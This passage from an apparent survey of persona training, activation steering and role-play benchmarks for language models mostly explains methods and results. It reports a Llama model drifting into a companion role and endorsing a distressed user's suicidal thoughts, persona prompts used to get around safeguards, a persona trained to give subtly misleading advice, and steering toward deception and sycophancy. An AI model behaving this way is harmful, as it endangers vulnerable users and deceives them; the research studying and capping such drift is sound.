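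The self-labelled pairs come from a larger unlabelled pool. The reward model keeps the pairs on which it is confident, and a language model rewrites the rejected reply in the doubtful ones. One kind of rewriting changes the speaker, so that a reply written for Hermione Granger becomes the rejected answer for Severus Snape. The label on such a pair doesn't depend on a rater's taste, because the rejected reply was written for another character. More rounds did not always help. In a test that began with 4,800 labelled pairs, average accuracy rose from 61.3% to 63.1% after two rounds but was back at 61.3% after four.

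Fang and colleagues also released RoleplayPref, a set of 16,888 dialogues in Chinese and English with 1,108 characters. Six language models wrote replies to each dialogue, and the reward model scored them, so the labels are predictions of what the original annotators would have preferred. The labels cover consistency, which is a reader's judgement of the character, and attractiveness, which is how much the reader enjoys the reply. DPO on a sample of this data raised Qwen-2.5-7B's score on CharacterEval from 3.25 to 3.58, compared with 3.26 when a Bradley-Terry model supplied the rewards. On the researchers' own benchmark, which GPT-4o scores from 1 to 5, the gain was only 0.04 in Chinese and 0.08 in English.

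General-purpose reward models do somewhat better than chance at this task. *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested them on pairs of replies in seven categories, such as role consistency, safety and storytelling. The best open model chose the annotators' preferred reply 70.58% of the time, compared with 69.12% for GPT-4o and 67.55% for GPT-5. Two open models scored below 50%. The published percentages imply only 50 to 71 pairs per category, so small differences between models mean little.

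The researchers' own reward model, RoleRM, reached 88.32%. Trained annotators ranked five replies at a time, because people find it easier to rank replies than to score them consistently. The researchers then tried three ways of turning each ranking into pairs. Comparing each reply only with its neighbour gives four pairs, comparing the best and the worst with all the others gives seven, and using every combination gives ten. Training on neighbours alone did not converge, because the differences were too slight. The other two methods worked, and worked better after the researchers removed rankings on which the annotators disagreed. The final model also trained on general preference data.

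RoleRM's lead of 18 points overstates its advantage in judging characters, because its annotators followed much the same criteria as those who labelled the test. Even so, role consistency was its weakest category, at 80.28%. The benchmark avoids one of ACTOR's problems because the same model wrote many of the alternatives and rephrased the genuine replies.

These labels record raters' preferences. The annotators ranked replies by overall impression, including how vivid and engaging they were. For RoleRMBench, they kept a pair only if the chosen reply was better on at least one criterion, such as helpfulness, and no worse on the rest. Applied strictly, that rule excludes any pair in which the more faithful reply is less helpful. An innkeeper's refusal to take in a guest would never be the right answer, even if it suited his character, so a high score on RoleRMBench is weak evidence of how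 well a model evaluates characters who are meant to be difficult.

### Rewards that a program can check

Reinforcement learning has worked well in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Character-R1*, tried to make role-play checkable in a similar way. Before replying, the model has to state which of ten elements matters most at that moment, such as knowledge, worldview or emotion, and describe the relevant detail. It receives three kinds of reward:

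- The first depends on whether the chosen element exactly matches a reference label.
- The second measures how many words its description shares with a reference description.
- The third measures how many words its reply shares with a reference reply.

Some characters earn high scores more easily than others, so the system sorts characters with similar profiles into seven groups and rescales each reward by the running average and spread of rewards in its group.

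The training set had only 650 examples from CharacterBench, a benchmark that scores replies from 1 to 5 on measures including memory, knowledge and engagement. Qwen-2.5-7B's average rose from 3.726 to 3.832, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 3.589. Removing either the element rewards or the reply reward lowered the average by about 0.06.

A program can compute these rewards without error, but their quality depends on the references. Suppose the reference reply is Odo's "Upstairs. Coin first." The reply "Pay me before you sleep" means the same but shares no words with it, while "Upstairs. No coin" shares two of its three words but offers the room for free. Tang and colleagues intend the reward as a loose guide, and during training the overlap did level off well short of an exact copy, but the reward still does not distinguish a faithful paraphrase from a contradiction.

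The element labels in published examples include "memory" and "engagement", which are also measures in CharacterBench, so the model may partly have learned to recognise what the benchmark tests. The model's average on SocialBench, which was not part of its training, rose from 0.727 to 0.769, so at least some of the benefit extends beyond CharacterBench.

Much the same team revised the method a few months later in *CRPO* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which points out a flaw in scoring replies only against their own group. Suppose all four replies to a prompt are bland, with style scores of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. GRPO gives the last one an advantage of 1.7 and trains the model to write more like it. CRPO separates task rewards from style rewards and compares each style score with the character's past scores. If those average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the same reply gets an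 advantage of −3.

It also adds a reply written without any character description to each group, as an example of what to avoid, which makes distinctive replies stand out more from the group average. As the paper describes it, the style scores are then normalised a second time within this enlarged group. Mathematically, that would cancel the comparison with the character's past, so the generic reply may affect training more than the character's record does. A further component lets the model move further from its starting point for characters whose lines are hard to predict, and reduces the size of updates when the model can hardly distinguish the character's reply from the generic one.

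With Qwen3-8B, CRPO averaged 4.043 on CharacterBench, against 3.878 for Character-R1, 3.829 for GRPO and 3.701 for the untrained model. Removing the separation of task and style lowered CRPO's score the most, to 3.811, while removing the generic reply lowered it to 3.942. With the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, CRPO led Character-R1 by only 0.03.

The average combines gains on some measures with losses on others. CRPO raised Qwen3-8B's score for memory from 3.594 to 4.525 and improved most of the measures of persona, but engagement fell from 3.270 to 3.130 and human-likeness from 3.445 to 3.300. With Llama, engagement fell more, from 3.320 to 2.785. Rewards for matching a reference seem to make characters more accurate but slightly duller. A developer who wants lively characters would have to reward liveliness separately and decide how much accuracy to give up for it.

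Both methods use a single reference answer to stand in for the character and count distance from it as error during training. No one compares two replies and picks a favourite, so the labels don't fit well as either the character's preferences or a rater's.

### Training from a written statement of character

Some characters exist only as a developer's written description. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a full method for building such a character into a model's weights. Companies such as Anthropic already shaped their assistants' personalities through training but had not disclosed the details. The researchers used 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious ones, and three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

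The process starts with a "constitution", a list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous persona's list includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". Training then has two stages.

Each preference pair contains two answers to the same question. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, writes the chosen answer in character, with the constitution in its system prompt. The model being trained writes the rejected answer without those instructions. DPO then trains the model on these pairs, with a small likelihood term like the one in ACTOR. The method needs no human raters because the answer written with the constitution is always the chosen one.

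*Introspection.* The newly trained model writes about itself to fill in details of the character that the constitution's ten statements leave open. It answers ten prompts a thousand times each, including a request for an encyclopedia-style biography covering its beliefs and values. It also holds 2,000 conversations with another copy of itself. The researchers then fine-tune it on these 12,000 texts. A Llama model with the relaxed persona wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and listed guiding principles that restated the constitution.

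The researchers tested how well the personas held by telling the models to stop role-playing and answer as their real selves. A separate classifier then predicted the persona from each reply. Models with only a system prompt often reverted to sounding like a generic assistant. The fully trained models kept their personas best on average, ahead of activation steering, which worked well for two of the models but poorly for Qwen.

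In a second test, the original model wrote the first answer in its usual manner and the trained model had to continue when the user said "Tell me more". The classifier's score, which has a maximum of 1, shows what introspection added:

| Model | Preference pairs only | With introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Maiya and colleagues also measured which traits the models chose most often. They gave each model a system prompt with two traits, such as pedantic and supportive, and instructions to adopt one without naming it. An LLM judge then guessed which trait the model had chosen. They used 25,000 such choices per model to rank about 150 traits. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. The trained models also chose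 opposing traits less often, even though the constitution never mentioned those traits.

An LLM judge rated the trained models more coherent than prompted ones in 89% of comparisons for Llama, 93% for Qwen and 57% for Gemma. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, also wrote the chosen answers used in training, so it may have favoured text resembling its own. Training on these answers also taught the small models to write like a much larger one, which could improve coherence whatever the persona. The comparison with models that had only the first stage of training is fairer, since both had learned from the same teacher. The models that also had introspection training won 75% to 88% of those comparisons.

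The paper reports little or no loss of general ability, which is true for most benchmarks. But Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to about 47% with each of the two benevolent personas tested. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell 13 points with the malicious persona, but that persona's constitution includes giving subtly misleading advice, so wrong answers may be in character.

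The chosen answers reflect GLM 4.5 Air's interpretation of the constitution. Because the developer invented the character, there is no canon for that interpretation to contradict, and the developer can revise the statements if the result is wrong. The researchers did this, refining their lists after testing early models. But all 11 personas are ways of being an assistant. None has a past, a secret or a limit on what it knows, so the experiments do not show whether ten statements and some introspection could produce Odo Brack, who has to remember the siege of Harrow and refuse to talk about it.

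## What a persona changes inside the model, and steering from there

A character profile and a training run both affect the reply by changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads and writes. With an open model, researchers can record those numbers while the model plays Odo, compare them with those it computes as the default Assistant, and change them directly.

Llama 3.3 70B passes every token through 80 layers. Between layers, the token's state is a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer adds its contribution to that list. A second list of the same length can serve as a direction. Adding it to the state moves the state in that direction, much as "two steps east, one step south" moves a point on a map.

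### Finding a direction for a trait

Let h be the state at one layer. The direction for a trait is

v = (average h over responses that show the trait) − (average h over responses that do not)

Steering adds a multiple of v at that layer while the model runs:

h ← h + αv

Suppose the state had only two numbers. If it averages (3, 1) over warm responses and (1, 2) over cold ones, the direction for warmth is the difference, (2, −1). With α at 0.5, steering changes a state of (0, 4) to (1, 3.5). A negative α pushes the state towards coldness.

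Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) automated this process in *Persona Vectors*. Their pipeline needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, use it as follows:

1. A language model turns the description into five pairs of system prompts, a grading rubric and forty questions. One prompt in each pair elicits the trait and the other suppresses it.
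2. The model under study answers half the questions under both kinds of prompt.
3. Subtracting the average activations of one set of answers from those of the other gives a direction at each layer.
4. The researchers keep the layer where steering works best and test the direction on the other questions.

Base models don't reliably follow system prompts, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues adapted the method for pre-training by describing a character called Alex in the third person and asking what Alex would do. Lambert notes that the directions can also be used to monitor a trait without changing the reply, by measuring how far the activations lie along a direction.

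Feng and colleagues extracted directions for both ends of the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. An LLM judge scored how strongly the steered replies showed each trait, from 0 to 100:

| Trait | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23 | 45 | 85 | 98 |
| Nervous | 7 | 13 | 46 | 97 |
| Dependable | 69 | 94 | 94 | 93 |
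| Self-interested | 5 | 8 | 13 | 21 |

The model already scored near the top of the scale for dependability. Self-interest hardly changed, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training. A talkative innkeeper would therefore be much easier to produce this way than a miserly one.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared whole roles instead of single traits. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, including an editor, a jester and a ghost. In each role, the models answered 240 questions under five system prompts. An LLM judge removed the answers that did not express the role, and the researchers averaged the activations from the rest to get the role's vector.

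The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction with the next most variation, and so on. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among roles.

The first direction was nearly the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and leviathans were towards one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were towards the other. The default Assistant was almost at the consultants' end. On a scale where the most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, it was 0.03 from that end, but on the next nine directions it was at least 0.27 from either end. The main difference these models represent between characters is therefore how much they resemble the Assistant.

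Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis more directly, as the Assistant's average activation minus the average of the role vectors. To test whether it affects behaviour, they chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. A model playing one of these roles usually still calls itself a language model. For example, when they asked Qwen where it came from while it was playing an economist, it named the laboratory that developed it. When they steered it away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma began to write mystical, theatrical prose whatever role they were given.

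Models also move along the axis without steering. The researchers had three frontier models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near the Assistant when helping with coding and writing, but moved far from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI. In one conversation with a distressed user, Llama began to present itself as a companion and eventually endorsed the user's suicidal thoughts.

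The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. So a reply's position seems to depend mostly on the latest message, although the earlier conversation also influences it. Requests for a particular authorial voice also moved models away from the Assistant, which may be just what the user wants.

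To limit the movement, Lu and colleagues set a floor, τ, on how far the activations can fall along the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis scaled to length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along it. If the floor is 5 and the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v, which raises the position to 5. This method, called activation capping, worked best at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On prompts that use personas to get around safeguards, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of general ability. When the researchers replayed the conversation with the distressed user, the capped Llama's replies identified the danger and encouraged the user to seek support from other people.

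### Why the cap may work against other characters

The best floor was close to the Assistant's average position. Most characters lie further out, so the same floor would pull them back towards the Assistant. In Qwen, the roles least like the Assistant include the pirate, the poet and the comedian, which people might reasonably ask a model to play.

Anthropic, which supported the research, reports that steering models towards the Assistant made them more resistant to role-play prompts. Capping is milder because it acts only below the floor. In one example, Qwen still took on an unscrupulous role when capped but gave more ethical answers than the role called for, which helps safety but weakens the portrayal of a villain. None of the four ability tests measures how well a capped model plays a character.

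In principle, a developer could record where Odo normally falls on the axis and set a floor and a ceiling around that range. This might stop him from becoming an assistant, but it would not keep him Odo, because very different characters can have the same position. Lu and colleagues found that an angel and a demon lie about equally far from the Assistant.

An experiment with simulated users supports this. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on 720 real conversations, once as the user and once as the assistant. They subtracted the average activations for the assistant from those for the user to get a direction for "being the user". This direction pointed away from most of the assistant-like traits they tested, though not strongly.

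They used it on a model playing a struggling maths student. When the model had no profile of a particular student, steering raised its similarity to real students from 2.61 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, mostly by improving its writing style. Misunderstandings rose from 4% of messages to 19%, close to the real students' 22%. But the model overdid other behaviours, expressing doubt in 57% of messages, compared with 34% for real students, and making mistakes in 25%, compared with 10%.

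A detailed profile without steering scored far higher, at 3.50. Adding full-strength steering to a profile of a student's writing style lowered similarity from 3.49 to 3.20. With a profile of how the student interacts, weak steering helped slightly and strong steering hurt. The general direction for "user" was overriding the particular student's traits. The same could happen to Odo if a developer steered the model away from the Assistant and relied on the profile to keep him distinct.

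### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning compared

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared methods on 50 behaviours using Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 scored how well the replies showed each behaviour, from 0 to 100:

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
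| Stock personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak argue that steering adjusts a model's dispositions but cannot supply knowledge. A steering direction for Marie Curie might make a reply sound more scientific without adding the fact that she discovered radium.

Stronger steering did not close the gap. Trait scores peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell, while coherence fell throughout. Coherence averaged 49 for steered replies and about 88 for prompted ones. The steered average seems to include strengths at which the text had already broken down, so it probably overstates the loss of coherence at a well-chosen strength. The study steered only one layer, and another might work better for public figures.

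Bas and Novak name fine-tuning as a third method but report no scores for it. Feng and colleagues tested it on a benchmark that measures the Big Five traits in everyday situations. With Llama 3 8B, fine-tuning scored 9.61, steering 9.60, a prompt with a detailed description of the trait 9.43, and a prompt with a single adjective 8.39. For personality traits, the choice of method therefore matters little as long as the prompt describes the trait in detail.

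Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found one reason why ordinary steering can do worse than prompting. Ordinary steering pushes the activations at every token equally, but their measurements showed that a prompt changes the activations a great deal at some tokens of a reply and hardly at all at others. They therefore trained a small component that sets the strength of the push at each token based on that token's activations.

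They then compared the methods at the same level of coherence, averaging over three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steering at one layer | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained steering at one layer, strength varies by token | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained steering at all layers, same strength for every token | 91.3 | 83.6 |
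| Trained steering at all layers, strength varies by token | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the strength adds little once the method acts on every layer, so most of the improvement over ordinary steering comes from training the directions and using all the layers. The training examples come from the prompted model, so this kind of steering still needs a prompt that works. On a separate test of 500 concepts with the small model Gemma 2 2B, the full method scored 0.87 out of 2, compared with 0.73 for prompting and 0.71 for fine-tuning, though its answers became less relevant to the question. None of these tests involved a character with a history.

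### Building a character from traits

If directions exist for single traits, a developer might try to combine them into a full persona. Feng and colleagues tested simple combinations by steering a model with them and giving it a personality questionnaire rewritten as scenarios. Adding the outgoing and compassionate directions raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the compassionate direction from the outgoing one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness.

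The directions for different traits are not fully independent. The nervous direction overlaps with the careless one, perhaps because writers often describe anxious people as distracted. A developer who wants a nervous but meticulous clockmaker may have to subtract some of the careless direction.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested combinations more systematically, steering Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. It calls a trait natural if the model already shows it strongly and steerable if it appears only under steering. Some pairs of steerable traits collapsed, meaning that both traits scored more than 20 points lower than they did alone. No pair that included a natural trait collapsed. However, the paper applied each direction at full strength, so a pair could push the model much harder than a single trait did. Some of the failed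 pairs might work at lower strengths.

A combination that works in one model may also fail in another. Sixteen of the 19 traits were steerable in Qwen3-8B, but only seven were in gpt-oss-20b, where four others hardly responded.

Even if trait vectors added together perfectly, they would leave out much of a character. Odo and a neighbouring innkeeper could have identical personality scores even though one hates the king and the other worships him. Odo also changes the subject when anyone mentions the siege of Harrow. Ordinary steering cannot make him follow that rule by itself, because it adds the same vector whatever the conversation is about.

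A single direction for Odo's whole character would not solve this. A role vector in the Assistant Axis study averages answers to 240 questions. If Odo behaved unusually on one of them, that behaviour would make up about 0.4% of the average, and steering would add that small contribution on every subject.

Traits are more useful for changing a character's manner from one moment to the next. In Feng and colleagues' conversation system, the model reads the profile and the latest message before each reply and chooses a strength for each trait. In one scenario, Marcus Johnson, who runs a food truck, is invited to join a trade association while customers are queuing. Without steering, the model has him accept politely and ask for time, while with steering he answers "Yeah, yeah, I hear you" and complains about his generator. An LLM judge preferred the steered replies in 73% to 91% of comparisons,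 depending on the model.

The prompt still supplies Marcus's name, trade and troubles, and steering makes him sound harassed. Using the two methods this way seems right for Odo too. Heyman and Vandeputte found that the two methods can reinforce each other, at least for formatting rules. With Gemma 2 9B, adding steering to the prompt raised compliance from 86% to 93% with almost no loss of coherence, although some other models became less coherent.

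### How deep the adoption goes

A model can introduce itself as Odo and still process the conversation much as the Assistant would. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in Gemma 3 4B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents the model's activations using a few active "features" from a large set. Many features correspond to something recognisable. They compared the default Assistant, characters in stories the model wrote, and four assigned personas: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog.

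Many of the Assistant's features stayed active when the model played a persona. One that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of replies from the Assistant and from every persona, including the dog. In the stories, the features for the Assistant's traits and identity were almost always inactive, apart from one in an early layer. Danilov and colleagues conclude that an assigned persona is an addition to the Assistant, while a story character is not.

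Some of the difference may come from the format, since a persona answers a user who has feelings to validate, whereas a story has no such user. The persona prompts were also as short as "You are X", so a full profile might displace more of the Assistant.

The researchers also found two features that seem to mark immersion in a role. One was active in 4% of the Assistant's replies, 45% of the teacher's and nearly all of the other personas'. When the researchers suppressed these features, the replies read like the Assistant trying to play a character.

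*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) examines whether a model playing a historical figure represents that figure's outdated beliefs as true or merely states them. For example, Charles Darwin would have accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the luminiferous aether, which modern physics rejects. The study used ten historical figures and five general types from past eras, mainly with Llama 3.3 70B.

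They mainly used a truth probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, trained on 800 true and 800 false statements. They scaled its output so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. They then measured how much the score changed for false claims that the persona would have believed.

They also tested behaviour. In one test, the model's previous turn contains the claim and the user replies, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another, the user asks a question whose answer depends on the claim. For comparison, they included models with emergent misalignment, which make false claims about subjects such as historical atrocities.

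| Llama 3.3 70B after | Change in truth score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that causes emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After fine-tuning, the models answered 98% of questions about identity in character, but what they represented as true hardly changed. System prompts and biographical examples also had little effect on the truth representation. Open Character Training, which uses a written constitution and introspection, changed this representation more. After it, the models also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

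The comparison with emergent misalignment is less clear than it looks in the table. The +0.28 covers the two kinds of statement, out of thirteen, that moved most. The +0.12 is also uncertain, because the paper gives the same number for a different measurement at an earlier layer.

In one reply that Sturgeon and colleagues published, the fine-tuned Darwin backs down when the user challenges him about the aether, calling the question "quite beyond my competence". A modest naturalist might have said that, so backing down could be good acting. But modesty alone cannot explain why, under the same challenge, the fine-tuned models defended claims that were both true and accepted at the time in 65% of cases, compared with 14% for the false ones. Modern knowledge seems to determine which of the character's opinions the models abandon.

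The probe may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds, so a low score does not prove that the model disbelieves it. The reasoning test matters more for role-play, because a model can play Darwin without believing in the aether, but to be convincing it should use the aether when explaining how sunlight reaches the Earth. The fine-tuned models reasoned from the persona's false beliefs only about a third of the time, which would be a serious weakness in historical fiction.

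**PersonaScope** is a set of 30 tests that Berczi, Kim and colleagues released in June 2026 and describe as a work in progress. It gives two scores, each from 0 to 1. Persona-adoption depth measures whether the model identifies as the character and keeps doing so under pressure, such as when the user asks it to step out of the role. Value drift measures how far the model's answers to moral and potentially harmful questions move from the default.

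GPT-4.1 said it was Voldemort under every method they tried, but the scores differed widely:

| Method | Depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 biographical examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt with an instruction to answer in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| System prompt reading only "You are Lord Voldemort." | 0.85 | 0.18 |

The instruction to answer in character had a large effect. Given only the name, GPT-4.1 still claimed the identity but gave far fewer of the answers Voldemort would give. With the full system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B reached a depth of 0.96, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 0.35.

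A reader of the post doubted that a prompt could match fine-tuning, because Open Character Training had found prompted personas easy to dislodge. That study used small models, and larger ones may follow system prompts more faithfully. The post's result held when the researchers reworded the prompt and when a second judge scored the answers. The wording of the test questions matters more. When the researchers replaced leading questions with open ones, the rate at which Voldemort justified modern knowledge in character fell from 0.94 to 0.55. They use the open questions for their main scores, but most of those scores come from only eight samples per question.

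Five of the six parts of value drift measure harmful or misaligned answers, so the metric doesn't show how faithfully a model plays a character. A model playing Marie Curie can adopt her identity completely and score near zero. It could score the same if its Curie made harmless decisions that the real one never would have made.

PersonaScope and the truth probes also measure different aspects of how deeply a model adopts a persona. Both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B. Under a system prompt, the model held firmly to Voldemort's identity but hardly changed how it represented the false beliefs of historical figures. The studies used different characters, so the results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a model can resist leaving a role and still rely on its own knowledge of the world while playing it.

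## Datasets and scores for persona fidelity

Odo Brack hates the king's taxes, but he need not mention them when a guest orders soup. An exact definition of persona fidelity has to allow for this, because a reply that recited his whole profile would be as unconvincing as one that ignored it. Peng and Shang (2024), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Global Faithfulness in Persona-driven Role-playing*, divide a profile into single statements and apply one of two standards to each:

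- If the statement bears on the question, the reply should express it.
- If it does not, the reply only has to avoid contradicting it.

A reply is fully faithful if it meets the right standard for every statement. Few replies do, so Peng and Shang also define a score. For each statement, let g be the probability that it bears on the question, e the probability that the reply expresses it, and c the probability that the reply contradicts it. The probability that the reply meets the standard is

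g·e + (1 − g)(1 − c)

Adding this up over the whole profile gives the expected number of statements that the reply respects. Most statements in a long profile have nothing to do with any one question, so even an empty reply earns a high total. Subtracting the total for a reply that neither expresses nor contradicts anything leaves

score = sum of [g·e − (1 − g)·c]

Suppose a player asks Odo what he thinks of the king's new tax, and Odo's profile has three statements: he hates the king's taxes (g = 1), a tax collector took his mule (g = 0.5), and he is a widower (g = 0).

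| Reply | Hates taxes | Lost his mule | Widower | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "They had my mule for the last one." | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.3 |
| "Robbery. My wife says so every morning." | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| "Couldn't say. Will you want supper?" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula penalizes contradictions only of irrelevant statements. If Odo answers "A fair tax from a fair king", he contradicts the most relevant statement in his profile and still scores 0, the same as when he changes the subject. Subtracting c for every statement, whatever its relevance, would fix this.

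Secrets are harder to score. One of Peng and Shang's test characters is Eve, a spy who tells the public she is a cybersecurity consultant. If a stranger asks about her job, the statement about her real employer is relevant, so revealing it raises her score. Peng and Shang also acknowledge that every statement counts equally and that near-duplicates count twice.

In practice, two small classifiers trained on GPT-4's labels estimate the probabilities. They match those labels about 90% of the time. To check the score, people rated replies from seven systems playing Eve and two other invented characters, Alice the guitarist and Bob the professor. GPT-4's statement-by-statement scores had a rank correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 with the human ratings. When GPT-4 gave each reply a single overall grade, the correlation was 0.92 for Alice, who has 8 statements, but only 0.81 for Eve, who has 30. Ranking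 seven systems is an easy test, especially as one had never seen the profiles, but the pattern fits Peng and Shang's observation that a judge giving an overall grade tends to reward a reply for containing something correct and to miss what it leaves out or gets wrong.

The score also shows where a reply failed. One reply scored low because Alice didn't say where she plays music and contradicted the statement that she is introverted. Peng and Shang also used the score to choose DPO pairs, starting from only 100 pairs per character. With this training, human ratings of a system that retrieved five statements about Eve for each question rose from 5.8 to 7.0 out of 10.

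This definition covers only what is in the profile, so the Valjean who hires a lawyer could still score well if the profile leaves out that he would rather confess.

### The main datasets

Most benchmarks do not formally define fidelity and rely on questions, reference answers and judges. Chen and colleagues separate general role-playing ability, such as fluency and willingness to take part, from fidelity to a particular character, but many benchmarks average scores for the two.

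PersonaChat, from 2018, gave crowdworkers a few sentences about an invented person, such as "I like to ski", and had them chat in pairs as those people. *PersonaArena* (Shi, Lian and colleagues, 2026) objects that most people cannot convincingly act as someone else, so even the human replies may be poor examples. *RoleLLM* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) instead used named characters from film and television in its RoleBench dataset. In the same month, *InCharacter* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) began testing characters' personalities.

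CharacterEval followed in 2024 with Chinese characters. *PsyPlay* (2025) describes it as covering conversational ability, consistency with the character, attractiveness and personality. CharacterBench came at the end of 2024, with many more characters and its own trained judge. *PersonaGym* (Samuel, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to write questions suited to each persona. CoSER (2025) again drew on novels and tested whole scenes.

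| Dataset | Source of characters | Size | Language | Task | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaChat (2018) | Profiles by crowdworkers | 1,155 profiles, about 11,000 chats | English | Continue a chat | Match with the human reply; people |
| RoleBench (2023) | Film and TV scripts | 100 characters, 168,093 samples | English, some Chinese | Follow instructions in character | Word overlap; GPT-4; people |
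| InCharacter (2023) | Mostly fiction | 32 characters, 14 questionnaires | English, Chinese | Answer an interviewer | LLM judge, checked against people's view of the character |
| CharacterEval (2024) | Novels and scripts | 77 characters, 1,785 dialogues | Chinese | Continue a dialogue | Trained reward model |
| PersonaGym (2024) | Written by GPT-4o | 200 personas, 10,000 questions | English | Answer tailored questions | Two LLM judges |
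| CharacterBench (2024) | Fiction, celebrities, everyday people | 3,956 characters, 22,859 samples | Chinese, English | Reply to a targeted message | Trained judge |
| CoSER (2025) | 771 novels | 17,966 characters, 29,798 conversations | English | Act out a scene | LLM judge that deducts points |
| PersonaArena (2026) | Blog posts | 1,000 personas, 10 per run | English | Act in a simulated scene | Three LLM judges and a referee |

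Other tests each cover one part of fidelity. LifeChoice tests characters' decisions, several newer benchmarks test what a character knows at a given point in the story, and Moral RolePlay compares how well models play heroes and villains.

### Speaking in a character's voice

RoleBench mostly tests whether a model can imitate a character's voice. In one item, the model plays Hannibal Lecter and has to count a list of three fruits. The reference answer begins "Three, my dear" and later calls the fruits a "charming little selection". About 88% of the samples are general tasks like this one, and the rest are questions about the character's own life. The Lecter item can show whether a model has captured his manner, but it doesn't test how he would make a decision.

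The dataset is also the training material for RoleLLM, which Wang and colleagues built in four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes a description and a list of catchphrases for each character. The researchers check these and add dialogue from the script.
2. GPT-4 answers general instructions in character. Its prompt contains the description and the five most relevant exchanges from the script, formatted as earlier turns of the same chat.
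3. GPT-3.5 reads the profile in pieces and writes questions and answers about the character's life. It also rates its confidence in each question, so that the researchers can remove vague or invented ones.
4. The researchers fine-tune a small open model on all of this, with the character's name, description and catchphrases in the system prompt.

They scored the results with ROUGE-L, the measure of word overlap, against three kinds of reference answer. One was in the character's style, one was a plain correct answer, and one tested knowledge of the character. These were the scores in 2023:

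| System | Style | Correctness | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B before training | 12.9 | 12.3 | 25.5 |
| Llama 7B after training (RoleLLaMA) | 32.9 | 37.6 | 38.1 |
| GPT-4 with the prompt from step 2 | 57.6 | 53.2 | 32.3 |

GPT-4 leads by 25 points on style, but it also wrote the style references using the same prompt. When three graduate students compared the systems' replies on a sample of the test, they preferred the trained 7-billion-parameter model to GPT-4 52% of the time. GPT-4's lead therefore probably reflects the similarity of its replies to references it wrote more than its skill at role-play.

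Knowledge was harder to transfer than style. On ten characters absent from its training data, RoleLLaMA scored 41.3 for style, compared with 13.2 for the untrained model, but only 25.7 for knowledge, compared with 25.5. A description and some catchphrases were enough for it to imitate a new character's style, but not to answer questions about facts it had not been given. For characters in the training data, the questions from step 3 accounted for most of the gain, raising the knowledge score from 21.4 to 38.1.

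### Interviewing a character

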